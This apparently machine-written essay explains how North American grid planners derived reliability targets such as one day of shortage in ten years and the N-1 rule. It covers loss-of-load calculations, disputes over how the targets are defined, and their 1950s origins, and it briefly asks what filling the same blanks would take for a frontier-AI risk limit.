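# How grid operators chose numerical reliability targets and what that teaches about acceptable AI risk thresholds

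## What reliability targets are and what they limit

A reliability target limits how often, or in what circumstances, a power system may fail its customers. North American electricity planners mainly use two. Under the one-in-ten standard, they arrange enough generating capacity that they expect supply to fall short on about one day in ten years. Under the N-1 rule, they design and run the grid to keep working after the sudden loss of any one component, such as a power line, a transformer or a generator.

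Both standards are attempts to settle how much failure to accept, and neither is a guarantee against blackouts. Congress made grid reliability rules mandatory in 2005. Staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the agency that oversees the interstate grid, write in FERC's *Reliability Primer* that Congress did not "outlaw" blackouts and that nobody can promise they will not happen.

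### Keeping supply and demand in balance

Storing electricity in bulk has long been expensive (batteries are now changing that), so operators have to match supply to demand at every moment. A mismatch shows up in the grid's frequency. Alternating current in North America cycles 60 times a second, and the big generators across a region spin in step with it. When customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency drops; when customers draw less, it rises. Large frequency swings can damage turbine blades.

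Suppose, as in the primer's example, that a large generator in Kentucky fails. Within milliseconds, the momentum of the other spinning turbines slows the fall in frequency. Within a fraction of a second, the governors, speed controllers on each turbine, begin to let in more steam, and generators from Miami to Toronto make up the loss before any operator can act. If the frequency still falls very low, relays automatically cut off blocks of customers, because otherwise the whole system may collapse.

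Other shortages build over hours, as on a hot evening when demand stays high and solar output fades. Operators then work through a sequence of measures set out in the *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability rules. They ask the public to use less electricity, then call on customers who have agreed by contract to accept cuts. Next they lower the voltage, sometimes by as much as 5 percent, which dims incandescent bulbs and gives the "brownout" its name. As a last resort they shed load, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers. They usually rotate these outages, disconnecting one set of neighborhood circuits for 20 to 30 minutes, then restoring it and disconnecting another.

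California's operator ordered rolling outages of this kind on two days in August 2020, during a heat wave. More often, the earlier measures are enough. *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* (Howland, 2026) reports that better preparation and power transfers between regions helped operators avoid any planned blackouts in the bitter cold of early 2026.

A cascading blackout is a different kind of event, in which one component fails, the power it carried shifts onto its neighbors, some of those overload and disconnect, and the failure spreads faster than anyone can follow. On August 14, 2003, power lines in northern Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected while a control-room alarm was out of order. Operators tried for about an hour and a half to work out what was happening. The cascade that followed cut power to an estimated 50 million people in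 the United States and Canada, some for several days.

Rolling outages and cascades differ largely in how much control the operator has. In a rolling outage, the operator decides how much load to drop and where, and the rest of the grid stays intact. A cascade is uncontrolled, and crews may have to restart parts of the system from a complete shutdown. Operators sometimes choose a rolling outage to prevent a cascade. On July 2, 1996, a line in Idaho sagged into a tree, a relay wrongly disconnected a parallel line, and a blackout spread across the western grid. Similar conditions returned the next day, but when voltage began to collapse around Boise, the operator cut off customers to prevent another cascade.

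Controlled load shedding can still be severe. In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas raised demand, froze equipment and cut gas supplies, and operators shed a great deal of load. NREL, a US government energy laboratory, describes the social and economic consequences as serious.

### Adequacy and security

Engineers divide reliability along roughly the same line. Resource adequacy is having enough generating capacity and flexible demand to meet customers' load, allowing for plants that are down for repair or break unexpectedly. Operating security (NERC's term is "operating reliability") is the grid's ability to withstand sudden failures without uncontrolled loss of supply. One-in-ten is an adequacy standard, and N-1 is a security standard.

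A grid can have enough supply and still collapse, or run short of supply without collapsing. Investigators of the 2003 blackout summed up its causes as "trees, tools and training", and a shortage of power plants was not among them. In 2020, California had too little supply after sunset, but its network did not collapse while operators rationed power.

Planners usually express adequacy as a reserve margin, which is the capacity they have above expected peak demand, as a percentage of that peak:

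reserve margin = (capacity − peak demand) ÷ peak demand

A region that expects a peak of 100 gigawatts and has 115 gigawatts available has a margin of 15 percent. The spare 15 gigawatts cover broken plants, as well as weather hotter or colder than the forecast assumed. (Forecasters normally aim for the midpoint, so there is an even chance that the real peak will come in higher.)

In most of North America, planners set a risk target first and then work out the reserve margin needed to meet it. Of the 23 areas that NERC assesses, 14 list a criterion of 0.1 shortage days a year, which is one-in-ten written as an annual average. The resulting margins differ widely. PJM, the operator for a large part of the eastern United States, needs between 18.6 and 26.3 percent over the next five years. MISO, which covers much of the middle of the country, needs 8.1 percent in summer and 19.1 percent in winter.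 Part of the spread arises because operators count capacity differently, so an outsider can learn little about how safe a region is from its margin alone. Where an area supplies no margin of its own, NERC assumes 15 percent for systems that run mostly on fuel and 10 percent for those that run mostly on water.

These margins are now under pressure. In the same assessment, NERC finds that 13 of the 23 areas face adequacy problems over the next ten years because planned power plants and transmission lines lag behind demand from new data centers and other large users.

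### An expected frequency and a list of events

One-in-ten is a probabilistic standard that limits the expected frequency of shortages. Planners simulate the coming year many times, with different weather and breakdowns, and count the days on which supply falls short. The system passes if the average is 0.1 days or less. The criterion doesn't specify particular failures that the system has to survive. It also doesn't limit how severe a shortage may be, so a day when operators disconnect one suburb for an hour counts the same as a day when they disconnect a quarter of a state.

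N-1 is a deterministic rule. Planners and operators consider the loss of each major component in turn and show that the remaining equipment would stay within its emergency limits. They assume that equipment can and will fail without warning, so they do not consider how likely each failure is. After a real failure, the operator has at most 30 minutes to return the system to a state in which it could withstand the next one. Where they see a reason to, many operators also prepare for two simultaneous losses, such as around a big city or where two lines hang from the same towers and one lightning strike could disable both.

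Violations of N-1 are easier to detect than violations of one-in-ten. An engineer can test N-1 in an afternoon by removing each component from a model of the grid and checking what overloads. Testing one-in-ten against experience would take too long to be practical. If shortage days occurred independently, a system that exactly met the standard would have a 37 percent chance of getting through a decade with no shortage and a 26 percent chance of having two or more. A system with twice the permitted risk would still have about a 14 percent chance of a decade without a shortage. Real shortage days also tend to cluster, as California's did, which makes the record even harder to interpret. In practice, regulators have to rely on a model to judge whether a region meets one-in-ten.

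A flat reserve margin requirement of 15 percent is deterministic in form, since anyone can check it with a subtraction and a division, but in many regions the 15 percent figure came from a probabilistic study.

### How small a share of outages the targets cover

Most of the power cuts that people experience fall outside both standards because they start on the local distribution network, the lower-voltage lines that run down residential streets, for example when a branch comes down or a car hits a pole. Eto, LaCommare and colleagues (2019), in *Distribution system versus bulk power system*, traced the origins of interruptions using 2014 records from 90 utilities serving 45 percent of US customers. Distribution accounted for at least 94 percent of interruptions by duration and 92 percent by frequency. NERC puts the share at 80 percent. Utilities differ in which equipment they classify as local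 and which as high-voltage, which may explain some of the gap, but on either figure the bulk power system (the large generators and high-voltage lines that the two standards address) causes a small minority of interruptions. Generation shortages, which Eto and colleagues call rare, account for very little of that minority.

In 2024 the average US customer had 1.52 power interruptions totaling 611 minutes, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) in *Reliability Metrics Using Any Method of U.S. Distribution System by State*. Excluding major events such as severe storms, the figures were 1.04 interruptions and 126 minutes. Luck and geography have a large effect. The average in South Carolina rose from 167 minutes in 2023 to 3,137 in 2024.

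NERC puts an area in its worst category for supply adequacy, high risk, if NERC's models show supply shortages leaving more than 0.002 percent of the year's electricity undelivered. A year has 525,600 minutes, so if operators spread the shortage evenly, each customer would lose power for roughly ten and a half minutes. Customers in an area at that threshold could therefore expect to lose power to supply shortages for about a twelfth as long as the average American lost it to routine faults in 2024, excluding storms.

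The targets still matter, because the bulk-system standards exist for failures that are rare and shared. An average counts a million separate half-hour outages the same as one half-hour outage that hits a million people at once, but the shared outage is worse. A household whose street loses power can drive to a lit supermarket or a working hospital, while in the 2003 blackout people across much of the Northeast had nowhere lit to go. Customers' ordinary experience of power cuts is therefore a poor guide to whether the standards are set well.

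### Who sets which limit

Five kinds of body recur in the history of these standards.

- Utilities own much of the equipment and deliver power to customers. Many of them also plan and build power plants.
- Regional operators, such as PJM and MISO, run the high-voltage grid across many utilities' territories and in most cases calculate the reserve margin.
- NERC is a nonprofit that the industry founded as a voluntary council after the 1965 Northeast blackout. It now writes binding reliability standards and polices them through six regional organizations.
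- FERC is the federal agency that approves or rejects NERC's standards. It can order NERC to write a standard on a particular problem but cannot write one itself.
- State commissions regulate local utilities, including their distribution lines, and in most states have the main say over whether there is enough generation.

A new NERC standard starts with a team of technical experts. Industry groups must then approve it by a supermajority vote before it goes to NERC's trustees and finally to FERC. Once it takes effect, each violation can bring a penalty of more than $1 million a day, though FERC notes that the highest penalties usually go to egregious cases, such as those that end in a cascading blackout.

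That enforcement system covers security but not adequacy. Congress created it in what is now the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation § 824o*, aiming the standards at preventing instability and cascading failures and excluding local distribution. It also denied both NERC and FERC the power "to set and enforce compliance with standards for adequacy or safety". NERC must assess every year whether North America has enough generation and can issue warnings if it expects a shortfall, but it cannot order anyone to build a power plant. So N-1 is enforceable under federal law, while one-in-ten depends on state commissions, regional operators and regional councils that have mostly settled on the same number.

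### What a limit on acceptable risk has to specify

*Redefining Resource Adequacy for Modern Power Systems* (Stenclik, Bloom et al., 2021) describes adequacy planning as reducing the risk of shortages to an "acceptably low level". Before a planner can use that phrase, someone has to specify the event, its probability, the period, and who bears the harm.

The one-in-ten target counts days on which supply falls short by any amount, and it allows an expected 0.1 such days per year of running one region's grid. The customers on whichever circuits the operator disconnects bear the harm, and they are broadly the same people whose bills pay for the spare capacity. The event needs careful definition, because reading "one day in ten years" as 24 hours of shortage per decade gives 2.4 hours a year, which is a different and usually much looser limit. N-1 specifies the event in great detail but sets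 no probability.

A risk limit for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) has the same four blanks, and each is harder to fill. The event might be a number of deaths, a sum of money lost, or a model ability that would make such harm possible. The period might be a year or the lifetime of one model, and the choice matters because a limit on each model lets the total risk grow with the number of models. Many of the people exposed would never have used the product or had any say over its release. Could anyone fill in all four blanks, calculate whether a given model meets the limit, and persuade the people who bear the risk that the number is right?

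## How planners calculate expected power shortages

Planners call the expected number of shortage days per year the loss-of-load expectation (LOLE). In the traditional method, they estimate how often each generator breaks down and use that to work out how much capacity is likely to be out at once. They then compare the remaining capacity with each day's peak demand and add up the daily risks of a shortage over the year. They adjust the amount of capacity and repeat the calculation until the LOLE is 0.1 days per year.

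### From breakdowns to a table of outages

The method starts with records of past breakdowns. North American power companies began collecting these in 1963, and since 1982 they have reported them to what is now NERC's *Generating Availability Data System (GADS)*. Owners of conventional units of 20 MW or more have had to report since 2013. According to NERC's *GADS Data Reporting Instructions* (2024), the database holds the operating histories of more than 8,000 units, with over 90 percent of the generating capacity of the United States and Canada.

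From these histories an analyst can calculate a unit's forced outage rate:

forced outage rate = forced outage hours ÷ (forced outage hours + service hours)

Service hours are the hours when the unit was running. Planned maintenance doesn't count as a forced outage, because owners can schedule it for seasons when demand is low.

Take a system of identical 100 MW units that has to serve a peak of 800 MW every day. Each unit is out 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. With ten units, the system runs short whenever three or more are out, because at most 700 MW is then left. The binomial formula gives the probability that exactly k of n units are out:

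P(k) = n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(n − k)

With ten units, there is a 59.9 percent chance that none are out, a 31.5 percent chance that one is out, and a 7.5 percent chance that two are out. That leaves about a 1.15 percent chance that three or more are out. Multiplying by 365 days gives an LOLE of 4.2 days a year, which is 42 times the target, so the planner adds units and recalculates.

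| Units | Reserve margin | Units out in a shortage | Chance on any day | LOLE (days a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 3 or more | 1.15% | 4.2 |
| 11 | 37.5% | 4 or more | 0.155% | 0.57 |
| 12 | 50% | 5 or more | 0.018% | 0.07 |

Twelve units meet the target. Each extra unit cuts the risk by a factor of seven or eight. In these calculations, small changes in capacity near the target typically produce large changes in LOLE.

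The system needs a 50 percent margin, far more than any real region carries, because it is so small that each unit is an eighth of the capacity needed at the peak. If the peak were 8,000 MW and the units stayed the same size, 93 units would be enough, a margin of about 16 percent. In a large fleet, the share of units out of service at any one time stays closer to the average, so neighboring utilities that pool their plants can all carry less spare capacity.

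Real generators differ in size and reliability, so the binomial formula no longer works. Planners instead build a capacity outage probability table, which lists, for each number of megawatts, the probability that at least that much is out. Preston (2018), in *Evaluation Of Year 2020 IEEE RTS Generation Reliability Indices*, shows how to build one by adding generators one at a time:

F_new(x) = (1 − q) × F(x) + q × F(x − C)

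Here F(x) is the probability that at least x megawatts were out before the addition, q is the new unit's forced outage rate and C is its capacity. The total outage reaches x megawatts if the old units lose at least x while the new unit works, or at least x − C while it is out. The eleven-unit system has a 0.0112 percent chance of losing 500 MW or more and a 0.155 percent chance of losing 400 MW or more. With the twelfth unit added, the chance of losing 500 MW or more is 0.95 × 0.0112 + 0.05 × 0.155, or 0.018 percent, as in the last row above.

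A system of 32 generators can be in more than 4 billion combinations of working and broken units, but Preston's table for such a system has only 2,652 entries, which greatly reduces the work. The table assumes that breakdowns are unrelated, but events such as extreme cold can disable many plants at once.

### Adding up the year

With the table built, the planner looks up the probability of a shortage at each day's forecast peak and adds the results:

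LOLE = sum over all days of P(available capacity < that day's peak demand)

In the example, every day has the same probability of a shortage, so the sum is that probability multiplied by 365. In a real system, a few very hot or cold days contribute most of the total. The average number of shortages per year is still the sum of the daily probabilities, even if a heat wave makes several shortages likely to occur together, because expected values add up whether or not the events are independent.

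Doing the same sum for all 8,760 hours of the year gives the loss-of-load hours (LOLH), the expected number of hours with a shortage. Neither measure takes account of how large a shortage is. Expected unserved energy (EUE), the average amount of energy per year that customers want and do not get, does:

EUE = sum over all hours of the expected value of max(0, demand − available capacity)

If demand in the twelve-unit system reaches 800 MW for one hour a day and is far lower the rest of the time, EUE is about 7 megawatt-hours a year. If the peak lasts four hours instead, EUE rises to about 29 megawatt-hours, but LOLE calculated from daily peaks is still 0.07. Planners often divide EUE by total annual demand to compare systems of different sizes.

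Planners can also hold the power plants fixed and vary demand until the system meets the target. Preston did this for a standard test system from the IEEE, an engineers' professional association, and found that it could serve a peak of about 8,200 MW at an LOLE of 0.1, with a reserve margin of about 11 percent. When he relaxed the target to one shortage day every year, the same plants could serve a peak of about 8,670 MW, only about 6 percent more. A planner who underestimated demand by that much could therefore certify a system with ten times as many shortage days as the standard allows.

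### Simulating thousands of years

An outage table treats each day or hour separately. It is poorly suited to modeling batteries, whose charge at 8 p.m. depends on what happened at 5 p.m., or neighboring regions with their own weather and breakdowns. Many planners therefore use Monte Carlo simulation. They simulate the year hour by hour, many times over, drawing breakdowns and other uncertain conditions at random.

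Carden, Wintermantel and Pfeifenberger (2011), in *The Economics of Resource Adequacy Planning*, simulated a real but unnamed system this way, with a peak of about 36,000 MW. They estimated how demand responds to temperature and humidity, then applied this to 40 past years of weather to get 40 versions of demand for the year they were studying. They combined each version with seven possible errors in the forecast of economic growth. For each of the 280 combinations, they ran 400 sets of random generator breakdowns, making 112,000 simulated years for every reserve margin they tested. In each hour, the model dispatched the available plants and bought power from neighbors when local supply ran low, if the neighbors had some to sell and the lines had room to carry it.

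Including forecast error usually makes a system look less safe, even if the forecast is right on average. If the daily peak in the twelve-unit example is equally likely to be 700 or 900 MW, the average is still 800 MW, but LOLE rises from 0.07 to 0.41 because the high-demand days add much more risk than the low-demand days remove. In Preston's results for an older version of the IEEE test system, LOLE also rose, from 1.37 days a year with a perfect forecast to about 4 with 10 percent forecast uncertainty.

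In Carden and colleagues' experience, planners who ignore imports from neighboring systems arrive at reserve margins 4 to 8 percentage points higher than planners who include them. But neighbors often share the same heat wave, and in Carden and colleagues' case study, the power available to buy fell sharply as demand approached its extreme peak.

Pfeifenberger, Newell and Spees (2014), in *Energy and Capacity Markets*, report a similar test from a study for FERC, using a hypothetical region with a peak demand of 50,000 MW. The region needed a margin of 18.5 percent with no connections to its neighbors, 15.2 percent with its normal connections, and only 13 percent when its neighbors had surplus capacity. A region's requirement therefore depends partly on other regions' investment decisions.

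Simulated estimates also have sampling error because shortages are rare. At an LOLE of 0.1, 5,000 simulated years contain only about 500 shortage days. *Clarifying the Interpretation and Use of the LOLE Resource Adequacy Metric* (Tindemans, Stephen and Figueroa Acevedo, 2021) plots an estimate that settles at 0.1004, give or take 4.3 percent, over a run of about that length. Simulating more years shrinks this error but can't add weather that is missing from the record. Carden and colleagues' 112,000 simulated years contain 40 years of weather, each repeated 2,800 times. If none of those 40 years had a once-in-a-century cold spell, the simulated years don't have one either.

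### Several meanings of "one day in ten years"

Planners also disagree about what to count. Carden and colleagues found that most define one-in-ten as 0.1 shortage events a year, while others use the looser limit of 2.4 hours a year. At the time, the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, used the hourly version. In their case study, the system needed a reserve margin of 14.5 percent to meet the event limit but only 10 percent to meet the hourly one, a difference of about 1,600 MW, or several large power plants, for a system of that size. The margin with the lowest average cost was 12 percent. The gap was wider in the FERC study, where the same region needed 15.2 percent under the event version and 8.2 percent under the hourly one.

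The IEEE's working group on resource adequacy tried to clear this up in a 2022 paper with the same title as the 2021 presentation. Writing for the group, Stephen, Tindemans and colleagues define LOLE as a count of the periods in which a shortage occurs, not a measure of how long shortages last, so multiplying by 24 doesn't convert it from days to hours. The presentation uses rainfall to explain why. A weather bureau that has recorded ten days of rain in a century can expect 0.1 rainy days per year. It can't convert that to 2.4 hours of rain per year, because it counted a day with one hour of rain the same as a day with twelve.

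Stephen and colleagues then compare what the two limits allow. A system that exactly meets the daily limit averages one day with a shortage per decade, and that shortage may last from one hour to 24. A system that exactly meets the hourly limit averages 24 hours of shortage per decade, which could fall on 24 different days. The two limits are equivalent only if every shortage lasts 24 hours.

Real shortages are much shorter than a day. In a study of the Texas grid, Pfeifenberger and colleagues found that 0.1 events a year came to about 0.23 hours a year, and Preston found that 0.1 days a year came to 0.24 hours a year on the test system. In both cases, a target of 2.4 hours a year would permit about ten times as many hours of shortage.

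No single factor converts between shortage days and shortage hours, because the ratio depends on the shape of demand. Ibanez and Milligan (2014), in *Comparing Resource Adequacy Metrics and Their Influence on Capacity Value*, calculated both measures for areas across the western grid. Each shortage day brought fewer shortage hours in areas where the risk was concentrated in a few extreme hours than in areas where it was spread more evenly. Within a given area, though, the ratio barely changed as they varied the target from one day a year to one day in a hundred years. A planner can therefore convert between the two measures for a particular system, but has to run the model first.

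Other versions are also in use:

- European planners usually state LOLE in hours. Great Britain's standard is 3 hours a year.
- The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a planning body in the Pacific Northwest, counts years that contain any shortage at all.
- Some planners count separate events. EPRI's *Metrics Explainers*, from an electricity research institute, rank one event in ten years as stricter than one day in ten years, since a single day can contain two shortages. The ranking reverses if shortages run past midnight, because one event then covers two days.
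- WECC, the reliability council for the western grid, starts from 24 hours in ten years but applies the limit to every hour separately. Under WECC's *ODITY Threshold Interpretations* (2022), an area falls short if the chance of a shortage in any single hour exceeds 0.02 percent. If an area's risk were confined to 50 summer evening hours, this rule would allow at most 0.01 expected shortage hours a year.

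Planners also differ on what counts as a shortage. Some models count one as soon as the operator can no longer keep the required reserves on standby, while others count one only when the operator has used up those reserves and starts to disconnect customers.

The confusion still matters in legal disputes. The Attorney General of Washington's 2026 *Motion to Intervene, Request for Rehearing, and Motion for Stay* defines one-in-ten as either 0.1 events or 2.4 hours a year. It compares this benchmark with NERC's "elevated" risk category, which can begin at 0.1 shortage hours in a season. That looks trivial against the hourly version, at about 4 percent of the annual limit, but it is more than 40 percent of the limit under the event version if shortages last about as long as in the Texas study.

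### How much the inputs matter

Planners who agree on a definition can still reach very different margins because they choose different inputs. Carden and colleagues estimate from studies across the country that this choice alone can change the required margin by 8 percentage points.

Much of this comes from weather. Many planners took hourly demand from one past year and scaled it up or down. To see how much the choice of year mattered, Carden and colleagues scaled five historical years to the same peak demand and total energy. The required margin still ranged from 8 to 14 percent, because some years had one day of severe weather and others had two or three weeks of it. In a similar test on a system that got about 15 percent of its capacity from hydropower, changing only the year of river flows moved the margin from about 8 percent to more than 13 percent.

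Planners use many years of weather so that the result doesn't depend on a single year, but they still have to judge how likely each year is to recur. In the Texas study, Pfeifenberger and colleagues gave the extreme weather of 2011 a 1 percent chance of recurring, and the grid needed a margin of 14.1 percent. When they gave it the same chance as each of the other years in their sample, one in fifteen, the requirement rose by two percentage points to 16.1 percent. The weather record can't settle which of those probabilities is right. Leaving out errors in the demand forecast lowered the requirement to 12.6 percent.

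Breakdown rates are better documented, but they change. NERC assumes in its long-term assessment that equipment will perform as it has in the past. However, conventional plants had an average forced outage rate of 9.2 percent in 2025, according to Utility Dive's coverage of NERC's 2026 *State of Reliability* report, and the rate had rarely exceeded 8 percent before. In the twelve-unit example, raising every unit's outage rate from 8 to 9.2 percent would nearly double LOLE, from 0.59 to 1.09 days a year.

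Shortage measures also depend on how operators use batteries. *New Resource Adequacy Criteria for the Energy Transition* (2024), from ESIG, a nonprofit association of grid engineers and researchers, illustrates this with the same battery used in different ways during the same emergency. The operator can concentrate the battery's output to avoid shortages in some hours, or spread it out to make every hour's shortage smaller. Customers go without the same total amount of energy either way, but the number of shortage hours changes, and LOLE can change too. A planner whose target limits the number of shortage hours would prefer to concentrate the output, even if customers would rather have several mild shortages than one deep one.

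So a limit of 0.1 means little without details of the model, including its definition of a shortage, its weather years and their weights, and its assumptions about imports and batteries. Two regions that both report an LOLE of 0.1 may face quite different risks. A region can also loosen or tighten its standard by changing the model while keeping the same limit. If Texas planners adopted a limit of 0.1 events a year, for example, they would need a margin of 14 or 16 percent, depending on how much weight they gave to the weather of 2011.

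## How one day in ten years became the accepted number

When engineers began calculating expected shortages, they had no agreed limit to compare them with. Most settled on one day in ten years during the 1950s, but people who have since searched their papers for a derivation have not found one.

Billinton and Chu (2015) made the fullest search in *Early Evolution of LOLP* and added detail in a later presentation, *Early History on the Application of Probability Methods*. They started from a bibliography that Roy Billinton had presented in 1966. For each relevant paper, they checked whether the author used the loss-of-load probability (LOLP), named an acceptable value, and gave a reason for it. LOLP is the chance of a shortage on a given day, and adding it up over the days gives LOLE.

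### Four papers in 1947

Engineers became interested in using probability to size reserves around 1933 but published little until 1947. That year the American Institute of Electrical Engineers (AIEE), a forerunner of the IEEE, held a session on the subject in Chicago. Four of its papers became the basis for methods that planners still use.

*Generating Reserve Capacity Determined by the Probability Method* (Calabrese, 1947) illustrated its method with daily probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, or one day in roughly 3, 27 and 274 years, but did not say which was acceptable. Calabrese, an assistant engineer at Consolidated Edison in New York, described his measure sometimes as a number of days and sometimes as a fraction of time. Stephen and colleagues blame this loose wording for some of the later confusion between days and hours.

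W. J. Lyman calculated the chance of losing a given number of megawatts rather than the loss-of-load probability (LOLP), so he had no shortage limit to propose. *Outage Expectancy as a Basis for Generator Reserve* (Seelye, 1947) offered formulas for engineers with no training in probability. Seelye, a chief electrical engineer at Detroit Edison, thought a reasonable interval between shortages might be 20, 30 or 50 years.

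The fourth paper was *Probability Methods Applied to Generating Capacity Problems* by Loane and Watchorn (1947), two engineers at the Pennsylvania Water & Power Company in Baltimore. They studied a system that combined hydropower with steam plants. They treated anything from one day in 27 years to one day in 88 years as acceptable, and implied that one day in 8.66 years would perhaps be undesirable.

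Every interval these papers called reasonable was at least twice as long as the ten years the industry later accepted. The papers also agreed that the right level depended on personal judgment and local conditions, which is an argument against one number for everybody.

Loane and Watchorn's figures look oddly precise, probably because they stepped through evenly spaced probabilities on a logarithmic scale and then converted the results to years. A daily probability of 0.0001 is one day in 27.4 years. Halfway between 0.001 and 0.0001 on a logarithmic scale is one in 3,162, and 3,162 days is 8.66 years. Half a step below 0.0001 gives about 87 years, close to their 88. If they did work this way, 8.66 years was a point on the scale rather than an estimate of what customers would put up with.

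### Watchorn's change of mind

C. W. Watchorn returned to the subject in *The Determination and Allocation of the Capacity Benefits* (1950), which dealt with how power companies that connect their systems can calculate and divide the generating capacity they save. He now considered one day in 8 to 10 years reasonable, and his worked example used 8.66 years, the figure he and Loane had found doubtful three years earlier. He gave no reason for the change.

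The limit may have been loosened from 27.4 years to 8.66 years for a technical reason. Watchorn's condition for using the 1950 figure was that the calculation include the effect of errors in the load forecast. Including those errors roughly tripled LOLE in Preston's test, and the looser limit also permits roughly three times the risk. If the 1947 limits left forecast error out, the new limit might have required about as much capacity as the old one. But Billinton and Chu don't report that Watchorn made this argument.

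Later in 1950, commenting on a new paper by Calabrese, Watchorn wrote that one day in ten years was "both reasonable and adequate". He added that he had recommended it on several occasions and cited three of his own papers. Billinton and Chu looked them up and found the recommendation, without any explanation of how or why he chose it. (One of the three was the 1947 paper, whose acceptable range, by their own account, began at 27 years.)

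In 1951 he dropped the range and named only ten years. His sentence begins "It is believed" and again includes a condition: that the planner has evaluated all the factors affecting capacity requirements in the way the paper shows. Later planners kept the number without agreeing on the factors, as the disputes over imports, forecast error and weather years show.

### Other values in the 1950s

Watchorn was one of several engineers putting forward numbers. Billinton and Chu's review includes these:

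| Year | Author | One shortage day in | How the author presented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Watchorn | 8 to 10 years | A belief, with forecast error included |
| 1950 | Calabrese | 50 years | "Satisfactory", after voltage reduction |
| 1950 | Steinberg | 7 years | An example, with no justification |
| 1951 | Watchorn | 10 years | A belief, with all factors included |
| 1951 | Stranrud | 14.6 years | An example; each system should decide for itself |
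| 1956 | Steinberg and Cook | 7 years | Judgment, and other companies' views |
| 1957 | Kirchmayer and colleagues | 10 years | An assumption for a planning study |
| 1958 | Jones and Mierow | 7 years | A daily probability over 257 peak days a year |
| 1958 | Halperin and Adler | 5 years | Judgment, without voltage reduction; counts occurrences |
| 1958 | Limmer | 10 years | Calculated over 253 weekdays a year |

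The longest interval is ten times the shortest, but much of the spread comes from differences in what was counted. For example, Calabrese's 50 years counts only the days when lowering the voltage would not be enough. ESIG points out that he put the equivalent figure without voltage reduction at one day in 5.6 years. Halperin and Adler's five years also leaves out voltage reduction. The table's two extremes therefore describe nearly the same level of risk, apart from the difference between counting days and counting occurrences.

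Studies also differed in how many days they counted as a year. To save labor, early studies looked only at the peak hour of each working weekday, which left about 254 values a year, according to Milligan (2021) in *Resource Adequacy*, a training presentation for US regulators. The same daily probability therefore converts to a different interval depending on whether the year has 254 days or 365. Jones and Mierow's probability of 0.000555 is one day in seven years on their count of 257 days, but would be one day in about five years if every day of the year carried that risk. Stranrud's 14.6 years may be the ten-year target in another form, though the match could be a coincidence. One day in ten years is one day in 3,650, and 3,650 working days at 250 a year take exactly 14.6 years.

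By 1960 the published targets lay between one day in five years and one day in ten, and the choice within that range had little effect on how much a company had to build. On Preston's test system, allowing ten times as many shortage days let the same plants serve only about 6 percent more demand. If the same relationship holds for smaller changes, moving from one day in seven years to one day in ten takes about 1 percent more capacity. For a large utility that is a lot of money, but it is smaller than the errors forecasters routinely make, so an engineer who preferred seven years had little reason to hold out against colleagues who preferred ten.

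### The 1960 committee report

The AIEE had set up a subcommittee on probability methods in 1948, chaired by Calabrese. Much of its work was on data, and it published breakdown rates for generating equipment in 1949, 1954 and 1957. In 1952 an AIEE committee also issued tables of binomial probabilities so that engineers didn't have to calculate them. A working group of the subcommittee then compared the competing methods in *Application of Probability Methods to Generating Capacity Problems* (1960), applying three measures to the same example system: the probability of losing load, the probability of losing energy, and the average interval between outages.

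The working group did not endorse a limit. It wrote that choosing a satisfactory level requires "at some point the exercise of informed judgement", whichever measure the planner uses. It also warned readers to treat a loss-of-load probability as the probability that a specified condition exists "and nothing more".

In his written comments on the report, Watchorn suggested that one day in ten years was a generally accepted standard of reliability. He called it a tradition, though he had begun recommending it only ten years earlier, and thought that the "tremendous advantage of money saving" might justify departing from it. Four years later he was quoting the figure without qualification. Billinton and Chu find that virtually every relevant paper after 1958 used the same figure.

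### Why engineers agreed on ten

Steinberg and Cook attributed their figure of seven years to expert judgment, as Halperin and Adler did their five. Judgment probably explains why the limits fell in this range, since experienced planners would have rejected a shortage every year as too frequent and perhaps one a century as too expensive. It doesn't explain why the limits agreed, because judgments that took local conditions into account, as recommended in 1947, should have produced different limits for a hydropower system in Pennsylvania and a steam system in Detroit.

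The only reason Carden and colleagues found for the number in the literature they surveyed was that it roughly matched the level of reliability customers were used to. A company could have arrived at it by calculating the risk on its existing system and, if few people were complaining, adopting the result as its target. Casazza, a former planner at Public Service Electric and Gas in New Jersey, recalls in a 1993 book on the history of power transmission that planners based some planning criteria on experience, including the public or political response to poor service.

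Yet customers could hardly have told from experience whether shortages averaged one every ten years or one every seven or twenty. If shortages occur independently, the chance of a decade without any is 24 percent at an average of one every seven years, 37 percent at one every ten and 61 percent at one every twenty. Customers on the three systems could easily have had the same experience over a decade. They would also have missed many of the calculated shortages, because the operator could lower the voltage or buy power from a neighbor. Milligan suggests that in interconnected systems the "loss of load" in LOLP should be called "emergency import". Habit better explains why the number lasted. Carden and colleagues observe that customers rarely complain about reliability under the standard, so few people question it.

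We have direct evidence that companies looked to one another. Steinberg and Cook defended their limit partly by saying that it generally matched the views of other companies using the method. But their 1956 limit was seven years, so copying alone could have led the industry to a different number.

Companies that formed power pools to share reserves had a stronger reason to want a common target, because they had to agree on how to divide the capacity they saved. Casazza describes five methods. In the simplest, every member carries the same percentage margin; in another, the planner sets each member's capacity so that all members need their neighbors' help equally often. All five methods started from a target of one day in ten years for the whole pool. Without a common target, a member that planned for more frequent shortages could build less and rely on the others' plants. The 1950 paper in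 which Watchorn first suggested 8 to 10 years was also about dividing these savings. Casazza doesn't say when the pools began using the number, so they may have adopted it after engineers had already converged on it.

Watchorn offered an economic justification in 1957. Kirchmayer and colleagues had assumed one day in ten years for a study of how to expand a power system. They cautioned that it did not suit every system and that the industry needed a better standard that balanced the losses from failures against the cost of preventing them. Watchorn replied that one day in ten years already came fairly close to what such a standard would give, but he showed no calculation. His remark three years later about the "tremendous" savings from breaking with tradition is hard to reconcile with this claim, because moving away from one day in ten years would not have saved much if it had been close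 to the economic optimum.

The figure that spread in the 1950s did not come from a published economic calculation, although the idea of an economic standard was available. Stranrud wrote in 1951 that each system should consider the cost of reserves and the consequences of dropping load, and *On The Determination of Optimum Reserve Generating Capacity*, a paper in the journal *Operations Research*, treated reserve size as a quantity to optimize. The larger cost-benefit studies came later.

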